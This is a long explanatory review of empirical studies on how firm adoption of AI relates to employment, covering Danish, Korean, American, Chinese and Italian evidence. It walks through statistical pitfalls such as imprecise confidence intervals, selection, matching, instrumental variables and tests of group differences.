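Researchers may find no significant effect because the true effect is tiny or because their data are too noisy to measure it. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, helps distinguish these cases. An interval from −2% to +2% rules out any large change in employment. An interval from −20% to +20% is also centered on zero, but it allows for large gains or losses.

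Bonin and colleagues ran into this problem at the Danish central bank. In their monthly payroll data, adopters were 6% below trend after two years. When they repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the confidence bands ran from roughly −8% to +5%. The accounts alone would have shown no significant effect, even though that range includes a 6% fall.

If these are 95% bands, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points. An analysis that imprecise would miss a true 6% fall more than half the time. This is partly because annual data provide only two observations over two years, compared with 24 for monthly data, which makes a firm's earlier trend much harder to estimate.

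The bands are wide enough to contain the 6% fall in the monthly data but not the 11% fall by late 2025, although Bonin and colleagues write that the bands contain everything they report from those data. This doesn't mean the accounts contradict the 11% figure, because Bonin and colleagues had accounts only up to 2024.

Like most studies of AI adoption, the one by Aldasoro and colleagues relies on annual accounts. It has about three times as many firms as the Danish central bank's study, which by itself would make the confidence interval about 40% narrower. But using an instrument usually widens the interval, often by more than that, because the estimate relies only on the part of adoption predicted by data on the American firms. Without a narrow interval, the study's employment result isn't strong evidence that AI leaves headcount unchanged.

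Humlum and Vestergaard's estimate of zero is far more precise. They would almost certainly have detected a 6% difference in hours between their two groups. But many people used chatbots at workplaces that didn't encourage it, which narrowed the difference in AI use between the groups.

The 2025 version of their paper put the average time saving at 3%. Encouragement alone raised the share of workers who had used a chatbot by 35 percentage points, from 41% to 76%. If each additional user saved 3% of their time, encouragement saved about 1% of total working time. Even if an employer had turned all of that into job cuts, the 1% fall would still be within the study's 2% limit. The calculation is rough, and encouraged users probably save more than others, but it suggests that the zero estimate partly reflects how little time chatbots were saving.

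### Why two Danish studies disagree

Bonin and colleagues' 6% shortfall is three times the largest effect consistent with Humlum and Vestergaard's results, although both studies cover the same country and roughly the same period. One likely reason is that Bonin and colleagues compare adopters with firms that report no AI use, whereas many workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison group use chatbots on their own initiative.

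Timing may matter too, because the central bank's adopters all started using AI in 2023, while some of the employers who encouraged chatbots in late 2024 may have begun only months before. The central bank also found the shortfall only at firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, so a study that gives more weight to larger workplaces could miss it. The shortfall may also reflect which firms chose to adopt AI rather than an effect of AI.

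More recent data might help, because the central bank's estimate nearly doubled during 2025, after Humlum and Vestergaard's records end. Their study also covers a period when most people used AI through chatbots, before systems that do longer tasks on their own became common.

It is also unclear whether deeper use of AI would reduce employment. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even at workplaces that encouraged AI use and provided both a company chatbot and training. In the American data, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that employment tends to fall at firms that build AI into whole business functions and invest in their operations to support it. Once the researchers account for this, they find no such link at firms whose workers use AI only for individual tasks. The American result is a correlation, and struggling firms may be the ones that reorganize most. But providing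 a chatbot and training changes a workplace much less than rebuilding a department around AI, which few firms had done by the end of 2024.

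## Does AI change employment, or do growing firms adopt AI?

Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms before they adopt it. In South Korea's Survey of Business Activities, a typical AI user has about 340 permanent staff, while a typical firm with neither AI nor robots has about 130. Park and Shin found that firms that spend more of their revenue on research and development (R&D) are more likely to adopt AI. Such firms might grow faster than others even without AI, so any estimate of AI's effect depends on which firms a researcher compares them with.

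Two teams have used this survey and reached different conclusions. Song, Min, Choi and Cho (2024), in a report for the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, found no significant effect of AI adoption on employment using difference-in-differences. Park and Shin first matched adopters to similar firms and concluded that adoption increases employment.

### How matching works

The method is called propensity score matching. Park and Shin apply it separately to each year's adopters. For the firms that adopted AI in 2019, for example, it works like this:

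1. Collect the firms that adopted in 2019 and the firms that never adopted during the whole period. Leave out those that adopted later, because they may already have been preparing for it.
2. Use the data for 2018 to estimate each firm's probability of adopting. This is its propensity score, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* is a weighted sum of the firm's traits. Park and Shin use total employment, output per worker, whether the firm has a parent company, and its industry. A firm with *z* = −2.44 has a score of 8%.
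3. Pair each adopter with firms that never adopted but had nearly the same score.
4. Check that the two groups are now alike. The usual measure is the gap between their averages on a trait, divided by the trait's standard deviation. Researchers generally want it below 0.1.
5. Subtract the partners' employment growth from the adopters'. If an adopter grows from 300 staff to 330 and its partner from 280 to 294, the difference is 5 percentage points.

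The score is useful because many firms have a counterpart with a similar score, but few have one that matches them on every trait.

Matching changes the comparison group but not the final subtraction used in ordinary difference-in-differences. The matched estimate is valid if adopters would have grown like non-adopters with the same score had they not adopted AI, whereas the unmatched estimate assumes they would have grown like all the firms that never adopted it.

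That is an easier condition to meet, but it fails if something outside the score affects both adoption and growth. Park and Shin's score leaves out R&D, even though R&D strongly predicts AI adoption in their own analysis. It also leaves out earlier growth, so a firm that had grown from 200 to 300 staff could be matched with one that had shrunk from 400 to 300.

### What matching changed in Korea

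Park and Shin also ran the comparison without matching, using the same approach as Song and colleagues. The table gives both sets of estimates for permanent employment, in log points, with the unmatched estimate first in each cell. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 10% level.

| Year of adoption | Same year | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later | 4 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
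| 2017 | 6 / −6 | 7 / −4 | 13 / 5 | 2 / 12 | 2 / 12 |
| 2018 | 0 / 2 | 1 / −1 | −2 / −11 | 3 / 3 | |
| 2019 | 5 / 2 | 7 / 9 | 8 / 14* | | |
| 2020 | 7 / 16* | 8 / 10* | | | |
| 2021 | 7 / 5 | | | | |

None of the 15 unmatched estimates is significant. Three of the matched estimates are significant, but only at the 10% level, at which one or two of 15 tests would be significant by chance alone.

Matching hardly changed the size of the estimates overall. It raised seven, lowered seven and left one the same, and the simple average fell from 4.9 log points to 4.5. So the results with and without matching appear to conflict mostly because a few estimates are statistically significant with one method but not the other. Both methods are consistent with a gain of around 5%, but neither is precise enough to distinguish that from zero.

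The matched estimates are more convincing for firms that adopted AI from 2019 onwards. These firms resemble their partners more closely, with a remaining gap of about 0.1 or less on the measure in step 4, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for the 2017 adopters. The later adopters also show larger gains, averaging about 9 log points with matching and 7 without. However, all three significant estimates measure employment in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was pushing business online. About one in six Korean information and communication firms used AI by 2021, far more than in most industries. Because industry is only one of the variables in the score, a software firm could be matched with a manufacturer that the pandemic affected much more severely.

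The results for temporary staff are erratic. Five of the 15 matched estimates are significant, and four of those are positive. Temporary employment at the 2017 adopters rose fivefold relative to their partners after three years, but at the 2019 adopters it fell by 72% after two. Many firms have only a handful of temporary workers, so hiring a few more can multiply the number. Park and Shin conclude that adoption increases "either permanent or temporary employment", a claim that a gain in either category would support. They don't mention the 72% fall when they discuss the results.

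The finding of no effect isn't secure either. The unmatched comparison depends mainly on the assumption that adopters and other firms were on parallel paths before adoption. Park and Shin tested this assumption and, for permanent employment, rejected it for every year's group of adopters.

They don't report which group had been growing faster, but another Korean survey suggests it was the adopters. *사업체의 AI 도입 현황 및 영향에 대한 탐색적 분석* (an exploratory analysis of AI adoption at Korean workplaces; Kim [김], 2026) reports that 5.0% of workplaces used AI at the end of 2023, up from 1.5% in 2022, so most of these users had started within the past year. Yet between 2019 and 2023, employment at the adopters consistently grew three to four percentage points faster than at other workplaces. If adopters in the Survey of Business Activities were also growing faster before they adopted AI, that could account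 for the whole 5% gain, and matching firms on size would not correct for the difference in earlier growth.

Nam (2025) similarly found in *How many Years Does It Take for AI Adopting Firms to Realize* that Korean AI adopters are more productive than other firms, but that the gap is no longer significant after controlling for firm characteristics.

Like Park and Shin, a paper published by the Bank of Korea's research institute found higher employment at firms that adopted AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. But that paper links robots with fewer jobs, whereas Park and Shin link them with more. Because the two studies disagree about robots even though they cover firms in the same country, the 5% gain from AI is uncertain.

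### The same firms, two opposite answers

In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, the choice of comparison affects much more than statistical significance. Before using contract dates, Raymond and Dillon compared firms that eventually bought GitHub Copilot with firms that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many researchers rely on this simple comparison.

Technical hiring at the eventual buyers fell by 10.1% relative to the other firms, but their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. A researcher could therefore conclude that AI reduces or increases employment, depending on which of the two they measured. When Raymond and Dillon instead counted from the month each firm bought Copilot, the differences were smaller but still had opposite signs (−5.1% for hiring and +1.8% for headcount).

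Both gaps can arise without any effect of AI. The firms that later bought AI had hired unusually heavily in 2021, and their hiring then fell back towards that of other firms. Most of the people they had hired stayed, so headcount remained high. Suppose a firm has 1,000 programmers and loses 20 a month. It hires 40 a month for a year and 20 a month after that, so its headcount climbs to 1,240 and stays there. If the firm buys an AI tool at the end of that year, its monthly hiring will be half as high after the purchase as before and its average headcount will be higher, even if nobody uses the tool.

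Raymond and Dillon think published findings conflict because of two problems of this kind. In studies that compare firms, those that adopted AI were already growing faster than the others, which makes AI look good for jobs. Studies that compare occupations have the opposite bias, because programmers are highly exposed to AI and demand for them was falling for other reasons. Technical hiring began to decline in March 2022, ten months before firms could buy the business version of Copilot. Even at firms that never bought it, the monthly hiring rate fell by a third, from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

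They conclude that this wider slump accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022, because their estimates of Copilot's share range from 10% to 51%. The lowest estimate applies to every firm the average effect of reaching a contract review.

The true share could be less than half, though, because firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review might have cut hiring by more than the calculation assumes. The remainder also includes any effect of AI that didn't come through Copilot, such as managers leaving jobs unfilled because they expected AI to do the work. Interest rates and earlier overhiring therefore may not explain all of the remainder.

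Faster earlier growth makes AI look better for employment when researchers measure headcount, but it made AI look worse for hiring in Raymond and Dillon's own data. Even with headcount, it can make AI look worse if researchers compare each firm with its own earlier trend.

Even if AI has no effect on employment, it can appear to raise or reduce it, depending on the comparison. One firm's staff might grow by 8% a year in 2021 and 2022, before it starts using AI, and then by 4% a year because its boom is over. Other firms grow by 2% a year throughout. Two years after adoption, the AI user has grown by 8.2% and the others by 4.0%, so a comparison of growth rates suggests that AI added about 4% to its staff. But on its earlier trend the firm would have grown by 16.6%. It is now about 7% below that trend, while the others are still on theirs, so by this comparison AI appears to have cut its staff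 by about 7%.

The study of Ramp's customers, which found growth, is closer to the first comparison, and the Danish central bank's study, which found a shortfall, is closer to the second. Both teams took steps to reduce the problem, and the firms they studied differ in other ways, but a boom among early adopters could have made their estimates differ even if AI had no effect.

### What each design assumes

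The table lists the main ways researchers have tried to separate AI's effect from the growth of the firms that adopt it. One design relies on some patent examiners being more lenient than others. The last column is a judgement about the most likely error, since each assumption could fail in more than one way.

| Design | Main assumption | Likely error if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's own earlier trend (Danish central bank) | Without AI, adopters would have kept as close to their earlier trend as other firms did | Too negative, if the trend comes from a boom |
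| Matching (Park and Shin) | Nothing outside the score affects both adoption and growth | Too positive, because ambitious firms both adopt AI and hire |
| Contract review dates (Raymond and Dillon) | A review affects hiring only through Copilot | Too negative, if firms also cut budgets at reviews |
| AI use at similar foreign firms (Aldasoro and colleagues) | The foreign firms' AI use is related to employment only through adoption at home | Too positive, if good management or world demand raises both |
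| Patent examiner leniency | Chance decides which examiner a firm gets, and a grant matters only through the AI it protects | Too positive, because any patent can help a firm raise money |
| AI patents at nearby universities (Morse and Nain) | Local research affects the firm only through the AI knowledge it uses | Too positive, because universities also supply graduates |

Apart from the patent-examiner design, the designs that are probably biased upwards found growth or no loss of jobs, and the two that are probably biased downwards found declines. The same pattern would appear if AI had little effect and the designs' assumptions did not hold.

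The design based on contract reviews is less fragile than matching on a few traits, however. Hiring of accountants stayed steady, which is some evidence that firms didn't cut budgets at those reviews. Researchers who use matching have no comparable check, because they can't test whether firms with the same score had different plans.

### Which disagreements selection can explain

Selection can explain why firms that eventually bought Copilot had lower hiring but higher headcount. It could also explain much of the gap between the Ramp and Danish results. Some of the growth at American firms after their first AI patent could be due to selection too, since their revenue per worker had risen before they applied for the patent. A slump in technology jobs could explain part of the gap between more and less exposed occupations in US payroll data.

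Firm growth is much less able to explain the shift away from junior programmers. Raymond and Dillon compared jobs within the same firm and found that, after a contract review, the ratio of junior to experienced hires fell by about 15% in coding-heavy jobs relative to other technical jobs. A change in the whole firm's growth would affect hiring in all of these jobs. A slump that hit junior programmers hardest could produce the same shift, but firms with early and late reviews went through that slump at the same time.

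American companies that hired AI specialists in the 2010s grew, and Babina and colleagues found that they had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. Earlier growth therefore doesn't easily explain the result, though these companies may still have had better plans than others. They were also using a different kind of AI from the kind companies used after 2022, so their growth doesn't contradict a fall in junior hiring after that year.

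The main open question is whether firms that hire fewer juniors end up smaller. Employment at Danish firms that adopted AI fell below its trend, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that the foreign affiliates of adopting companies added senior staff and may have grown overall. The affiliates' earlier growth is unlikely to explain that result, because their parent companies decided to adopt AI.

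A longer history of each firm would help. With monthly payroll records going back to 2015, the Danish economists could estimate trends that don't depend on the two years after the pandemic began to ease. Kim also calls for longer panel data to test whether AI caused the growth at Korean adopters.

Researchers also need to follow hires, departures and headcount at the same firms for longer. Raymond and Dillon calculate that if the hiring shortfall continued, technical headcount would be about 3.5% lower after roughly two years, which is about the smallest gap their data could detect. But reviews happen about once a year, so by then almost every firm has had one and few remain for comparison. Software companies also sell upgrades and new AI products through contracts with fixed review dates, so researchers could repeat the design with AI agents that complete whole programming tasks.

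Contract dates provide little evidence about small firms, where both the Danish shortfall and the fastest growth among Ramp's customers occurred. Actually running the vendor's lottery would be a better test for these firms, but it would have to be large because winners and losers in that example differed by only 2 percentage points. If employment changes over two years have a standard deviation of 25 points across small firms, the lottery would need about 5,000 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, slightly fewer than Raymond and Dillon studied. A government that already subsidizes software for small firms could run such a lottery by choosing the recipients at random.

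## Manufacturing and services, high-tech and low-tech firms

AI's effect on employment may differ between sectors, because new products tend to add jobs and new processes tend to save labour. Service firms such as software companies write and sell AI, while factories often use it to change production. A carmaker that uses cameras and AI to inspect welds, for example, still makes the same cars but may need fewer inspectors. On this reasoning, AI should be better for employment in services than in manufacturing.

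A firm's sector, however, is only a rough guide to whether it uses AI for new products or new processes. Manufacturers of robots and chips also sell AI products, and service firms such as banks and insurers use AI to do existing work with fewer people.

### Two ways to sort firms

Economists also sort firms by technology level, usually with a method from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that ranks manufacturing industries by R&D spending relative to value added. Eurostat's *Glossary:High-tech classification of manufacturing industries* (2022) lists three high-tech industries: pharmaceuticals; computers, electronics and optical products; and aircraft and spacecraft. Chemicals, machinery and cars are in the next level down, and food, clothing and furniture are in the lowest.

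The OECD (2015) cautions that the ranking is relative and that a high-tech industry can also make low-tech products. A firm's level can depend on how detailed the data are. Aircraft makers are high-tech in the detailed list but one level lower in the broader list from Eurostat (2023), which groups them with makers of ships and trains.

Eurostat grades services too, by how knowledge-intensive they are, so every combination of sector and technology level exists:

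| | More research or knowledge | Less research or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Electronics, pharmaceuticals | Furniture, food |
| Services | Software, scientific research | Hotels, cleaning |

Electronics firms are both manufacturers and high-tech, so results about them are easy to misread. Yang finds that AI patents are associated with higher employment at Taiwanese electronics firms, which fits the idea that high-tech firms gain but not the idea that manufacturers don't. A study that compares "technology" companies with all others groups chip makers with software companies, so it can't show whether manufacturing and service firms differ.

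### Do AI patents go with more jobs in services?

Damioli and colleagues split their AI-patenting firms into 1,810 in services and 2,374 in manufacturing, and estimated their employment equation for each group. The AI coefficient is 0.033 in services and 0.012 in manufacturing. These estimates imply that a firm going from no AI patent families to one a year would have about 4.4% more workers in the long run if it is in services and 1.4% more if it is in manufacturing.

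The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. It is 0.093 for services and 0.421 for manufacturing. Damioli and colleagues conclude that the employment gain is limited to services, where the estimates for both of their patent measures are significant at the 10% level or better.

But one estimate can be significant and the other not even when the true effects are the same. What matters is whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. The paper doesn't report that test, but its p-values contain enough information to calculate it:

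1. A p-value of 0.093 means that the services estimate is 1.68 times its standard error, so the standard error is 0.033 ÷ 1.68, or about 0.020.
2. By the same method, the standard error for manufacturing is about 0.015.
3. The two groups contain different firms, so the standard error of the gap is roughly √(0.020² + 0.015²), or 0.025.
4. The gap is 0.021. Dividing it by its standard error gives a z-value of about 0.85, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

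If the true effects were equal, a gap this large would appear about 40% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for the study's other patent measures, including family size (how widely a firm protects its inventions).

| Patent measure | Services (p-value) | Manufacturing (p-value) | z-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patent families | 0.033 (0.093) | 0.012 (0.421) | 0.85 |
| AI patent family size | 0.033 (0.011) | 0.004 (0.726) | 1.7 |
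| Other patent families | 0.045 (0.001) | 0.003 (0.797) | 2.3 |
| Other patent family size | 0.027 (0.043) | −0.010 (0.299) | 2.2 |

Patent family size gives somewhat better evidence of a sector difference for AI patents, but still not enough to be confident. The difference is clearer for non-AI patents. If service firms do gain more jobs from patenting, this seems to be true of their inventions in general, so it is weak evidence that AI in particular favours services.

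The makeup of the sample also casts doubt on the explanation. Two-thirds of the manufacturers make electronics or machinery, industries that Damioli and colleagues themselves describe as suppliers of robots. Such firms have new products to sell, so they should add jobs too if the product argument is right. About a quarter of the "service" firms are in construction or retail, where few companies sell AI.

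The equation also holds sales constant, so it could miss jobs that manufacturers gained by selling more, though the same is true of service firms.

### Younger and older inventors

Damioli and colleagues also found a statistically significant employment gain only among younger firms. The AI coefficient is 0.032 for firms founded after 1990 (p = 0.031) and 0.009 for older ones (p = 0.610). The same calculation gives a z-value of about 1.0 for this difference, so it too could easily be due to chance.

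The sector and age results aren't independent evidence. The study's figures on how the groups overlap imply that 76% of the service firms were founded after 1990, compared with 59% of the manufacturers. If young firms gain more, service firms will appear to gain more even if sector doesn't matter, and a sector effect could likewise be mistaken for an age effect. Firm age is also uncertain because the data sometimes record the year a firm was consolidated, so an old company that merged in 2000 could count as young.

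Separating these explanations would require comparing young manufacturers with young service firms, and old manufacturers with old service firms. This would split the two groups in the published comparison into four smaller ones, so the estimates would be even less precise.

### American factories that adopted AI

Sectors that use a lot of AI also use a lot of other technology. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that across US sectors, the share of firms using AI has a correlation of 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and 0.90 with that of specialized software, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Comparing sectors therefore can't separate the effects of AI from those of digital technology in general. Comparing plants in the same industry is more promising, if researchers also know what other technology each plant uses.

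McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, measured AI use at about 28,500 US manufacturing plants. They helped the Census Bureau write questions for a mandatory 2021 survey, which asked plant managers about AI in six activities, such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and about specific technologies, such as machine vision. They combined the answers into an index of AI use. By this measure, 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, before generative AI came into wide use. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure.

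They expected a J-curve, in which performance falls when a factory adopts AI and improves later. A factory may have to rearrange production, retrain staff and run old and new systems side by side before AI brings any benefit. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use is associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity in a simple comparison that controls for cloud spending, management practices and other plant characteristics.

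To estimate AI's causal effect, the researchers used an instrumental variable based on the survey's question about barriers to AI. About 12% of managers reported a lack of AI expertise at their plant. Plants that didn't report this barrier used more AI, and the researchers assume that AI expertise affects a plant's results only through its use of AI. The estimates are far larger:

| Effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
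|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | −44% | −65% to −13% |
| Employment | −43% | −64% to −8% |
| Number of industrial robots | +51% | +5% to +117% |

The employment estimate in the December 2025 draft is −0.555 in logarithms, with a standard error of 0.243. This is the study's only evidence that AI reduced employment across the plants as a whole, and there are several reasons to doubt that its size is accurate.

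The estimate applies only to the plants, about 3% of the sample, that would use a lot of AI if they had the expertise but not otherwise. McElheran and colleagues stress that digitally advanced factories, which would adopt AI anyway, may have a much easier time. The plants in the 3% are less digitized than the average plant, so they may have worse data for AI to learn from.

The instrument also has only a small effect on AI use. Plants without the expertise barrier score 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, so the method multiplies any employment gap between them and other plants by about 12. If these plants were 2% smaller for some unrelated reason, that alone would lower the estimate by about 24 log points.

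Plant size could be such a reason. The manager of a small plant who has never considered AI would probably say that it has no use there or costs too much, not that the plant lacks expertise, so the plant would count as having no expertise barrier. The researchers control for many plant characteristics, but the draft is unclear about employment, the most important one here. It lists employment among the controls, which makes sense only if that means employment in an earlier year. If so, the estimate measures how much plants shrank. If the researchers instead left this control out when employment was the outcome, the estimate partly compares large plants with small ones.

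McElheran and colleagues test the instrument on groups of plants where it should not affect AI use, such as workshops that make one-off products. In these groups, plants without the expertise barrier were as productive as the others, as expected if the instrument affects productivity only through AI use. This supports the productivity result, but the draft reports no such test for employment.

The rise in robots is partly a result of how the researchers measured AI, because the survey's list of AI technologies includes AI-enabled industrial robots. Robots also cannot explain most of the lost jobs. The average plant has 172 workers and 1.7 robots, so the estimates would mean about 73 fewer workers but only one more robot.

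The Census Bureau published an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* whose abstract claimed "causal evidence" of the J-curve. The December 2025 abstract drops the phrase, and the team now writes that it does not aim to produce definitive causal estimates with the instrument, which seems right to me. The study makes it plausible that adopting AI disrupted production and eliminated some jobs in the short run, but 43% is not a sensible estimate for a typical factory.

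### Later growth among the survivors

McElheran and colleagues also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms over time. Between 2012 and 2017, firms became about 2% less productive for each additional standard deviation of AI use. This comparison uses fixed effects and doesn't depend on the expertise question, so it is better evidence of an early productivity loss in ordinary firms. They don't report the corresponding change in employment.

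Firms that had used one standard deviation more AI by 2017 had 0.8 percentage points more employment growth over the four years from 2017 to 2021, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. For a firm of average size, with 344 workers, the difference is about three jobs.

The large loss and the small gain come from different samples, years and measures of AI, and the study doesn't follow any group of firms through both stages. The results are therefore not evidence of a 43% loss followed by a recovery. A plant that lost 43% of its workers would also have to grow by about 74% to replace them.

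The growth result also covers only firms that survived until 2021. If the early disruption caused one AI-using firm in 100 to close, the jobs lost would outweigh a 0.8% gain at 99 others of the same size. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on survival and think some selection probably remains, which would make the long-run estimates too favourable.

The evidence for early job losses in US manufacturing is weak, and the evidence for slightly faster growth later is somewhat better, at least among survivors. The study covers only manufacturing, so it can't show whether factories differ from service firms. Among Ramp's customers, heavy spending on AI was associated with significantly higher employment only in the information sector, but that analysis didn't test whether the sectors differed from each other.

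### Older factories

An established factory may have more to lose from changing how it works, because its managers have built routines around what the staff know about the machines. McElheran and colleagues therefore used the same instrument but allowed AI's effect to differ between plants at least 25 years old and younger ones.

The employment estimate is −9% at younger plants, where the true effect could easily be zero, and −64% at older plants. In a direct test, the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. Damioli and colleagues do not report such a test. The instrument is also weaker among older plants. The usual measure of its strength is about 9.5, slightly below the customary minimum of 10, so the estimate for these plants is especially unreliable.

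Older plants made less use of structured management practices when they used more AI. These practices include reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure they know the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this decline could account for roughly half of the older plants' productivity loss. An AI system that predicts machine failures may reduce the need for workers to report problems, but the plant may also lose knowledge that only those workers had.

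A separate analysis of firms that doesn't use the instrument also supports the age difference. A one-standard-deviation increase in earlier AI use was associated with about 1.9 percentage points more sales growth between 2017 and 2021 at a five-year-old manufacturer, but only 0.4 points at a 25-year-old one. The gain disappears by about age 40. These figures measure sales growth, which doesn't necessarily bring more jobs.

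Younger firms do better in both studies, among companies that invent AI and among factories that use it. I trust this difference a little more than the one between services and manufacturing, mainly because of the sales results. But the evidence that age changes AI's effect on employment is weak, and both studies cover the years before generative AI.

### High-tech and low-tech firms

There is very little evidence on whether AI affects employment differently at high-tech firms. Damioli and colleagues come closest to using the OECD's division. They report in a footnote that they separated high-tech from low-tech manufacturers and found no significant link between patents and employment in either group, for AI patents or any others, but they don't publish the estimates.

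Such a test could easily have missed a real effect. If each group contained half of the manufacturers, the standard error of the AI coefficient would be about 0.021. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect were at least about 0.06, more than twice the estimate for the full sample. The footnote is therefore weak evidence about whether AI patents add jobs at high-tech manufacturers.

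*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) does find a clear difference among the largest American companies. The study used a language model to score AI use in companies' annual reports from 2016 to 2025, from 1 (no current use) to 5 (central to the business). It then compared each company's headcount with its own headcount in years when it scored 1, allowing for changes common to all companies in a given year. The table gives the difference in headcount in log points.

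| AI score | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (exploring) | 7.3 | −5.9 |
| 3 (in some products or processes) | 10.0 | −2.4 |
| 4 (in production) | 24.7 | −5.7 |
| 5 (central to the business) | 36.4 | 19.9 |

Technology companies with a score of 4 had about 28% more staff than in their years without AI, while other companies with that score had about 6% fewer. The gap remains when Yu and colleagues compare companies only with others in the same sector and year, so a general boom in technology doesn't explain it.

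However, the statistical significance is probably overstated. The small standard errors suggest that the researchers treated every year of a company's data as independent, although headcount usually changes little from year to year. The estimate for other companies with a score of 5 is also fragile, because it relies on only 19 of them.

Yu and colleagues think the link exists mostly because large companies adopt more AI, since they have more data and can spread its cost over more sales. The study's fixed effects remove lasting differences in size, but companies may still have adopted more AI as they grew.

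*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reports that larger public companies are more likely to start using OpenAI's product for businesses, and that this holds when technology and research-heavy industries are excluded. Selection by size could therefore affect estimates for both high-tech and low-tech firms.

The "technology" group in the S&P 500 study also differs from the OECD's high-tech industries. It includes software companies as well as chip and computer hardware makers, but not drug makers. Yu and colleagues moved Amazon and Tesla into it, so hiring in Amazon's warehouses and Tesla's car factories counts as growth at technology companies. The results apply more to very large, fast-growing companies than to research-intensive firms in general.

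Firms outside high-tech industries also seem to grow after investing in AI, though high-tech firms might gain more. Babina and colleagues left out the technology sector and still found that firms investing in AI grew faster. Excluding high-tech industries made little difference to the estimates of Hampole and colleagues, and Morse and Nain also found their positive link in patents outside information technology.

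### Evidence from China and Italy

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Technology Influence Labor Share* (2025) uses 31,467 yearly observations of Chinese listed companies from 2012 to 2022. Companies with more AI patents paid a larger share of their revenue to employees. This link was stronger at high-tech companies, but it concerns the labour share, not employment. The paper's main explanation is that companies with more AI patents also had higher shares of graduates, technical staff and researchers.

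A company's labour share can rise even as it cuts jobs. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 million yuan and pays 14 million to 100 workers. If it replaces them with 80 better-paid specialists who cost 16 million, its labour share rises from 14% to 16% while employment falls by 20%. The paper notes that its measure doesn't directly reflect changes in the size of the workforce.

The difference between high-tech and other companies is also uncertain. The paper finds the link "more obvious" at high-tech companies but describes no test of the difference. It classifies companies under a Chinese ministry's rules for recognizing high-tech enterprises, so its groups may not match the OECD's. It controls for year, industry and province but not for company fixed effects. A company that has always employed many researchers could therefore have both more AI patents and a higher labour share without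 either causing the other.

Another Chinese study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Market* (Li, Li and Guo, 2024), found that listed companies using AI between 2012 and 2021 had more employees, especially if they were privately controlled or "asset-light", meaning they owned relatively little property and equipment. Many software and service companies are asset-light, but so is an electronics brand that pays other firms to make its products. The result is therefore at most indirect evidence for a difference between services and manufacturing.

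*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Heterogeneity, and Labor Market Adjustment* (Ceesay, Jallow and colleagues, 2026) compares two Italian companies, the bank UniCredit and the industrial technology company Zerynth, from 2005 to 2024. Two companies can't establish a difference between sectors, because any other difference between them, such as size, could explain the contrast. Their employment results were also in the same direction, with more AI patents associated with fewer employees at each company. The link between AI patents and labour-market outcomes was positive only when the researchers combined the two companies, which could happen because the larger company had both more patents and more staff.

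## Does the effect depend on what the AI does?

A camera system that spots cracks in pipes and a program that suggests new pipe designs are both AI, but they could affect jobs in opposite ways. If half of a group of firms adopt AI that raises employment by 6% and the other half adopt AI that lowers it by 4%, the average effect is a 1% gain, even though no firm had that result. Part of the disagreement over AI and jobs might come from averages that combine different kinds of AI.

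### Seven functions of AI

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Displacement or Augmentation?*, sorted AI patents by the human ability each invention imitates. They gave a language model the abstracts of 5.3 million US patent applications from 2007 to 2023 and asked whether each invention was directly related to AI. If it was, they asked seven more yes-or-no questions, one for each ability. They found more than 140,000 AI patents belonging to US listed companies.

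The functions are language, perception, engagement (interacting with users), inference, decision-making, learning and creativity (generating content). For example, Allstate's system for assessing car damage from customers' photos counts as perception. The average AI patent has about two functions.

Chen and Wang then worked out which jobs each function could affect. They used official US ratings of how much each occupation needs each of 35 skills, and judged by hand which skills relate to which function. An occupation is exposed to a function if it depends heavily on a related skill. Mechanics, repair workers and their supervisors are the most exposed to perception, while executives and managers are the most exposed to creativity. Chen and Wang measured employment in each occupation using Revelio Labs' online profiles.

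### Luck at the patent office

A firm may patent AI and hire people because business is good. To get around this, Chen and Wang use the leniency of patent examiners as an instrumental variable. The US Patent and Trademark Office sends each application to a group of examiners who specialize in that technology, but chance largely decides which of them handles it. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the share of applications each examiner granted that year, and subtract the average for the examiner's group. An examiner who grants 80% in a group that averages 70% scores 0.10.
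2. Add up the scores for all of a firm's perception applications that year. A firm with ten applications, all with examiners who score 0.10, gets a total of 1, so it can expect about one more patent than it would with average examiners. Do the same for the firm's other applications.
3. Use these totals to predict how many patents of each kind the firm received, comparing firms that filed the same number of applications in the same year.
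4. Relate the predicted patents to the next year's change in employment in exposed occupations, measured per 1,000 of the firm's total staff.

They repeat this for each function. The last column below shows what the estimates imply for a firm with 10,000 workers that goes from no patents of that kind to one.

| Function | Coefficient | p-value | Change in workers per exposed occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
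| Creativity | 0.612 | below 0.001 | +4.2 |
| Learning | 0.390 | 0.001 | +2.7 |
| Engagement | 0.354 | below 0.001 | +2.5 |
| Language | 0.324 | below 0.001 | +2.2 |
| Decision-making | 0.193 | 0.037 | +1.3 |
| Inference | 0.110 | 0.28 | +0.8 |
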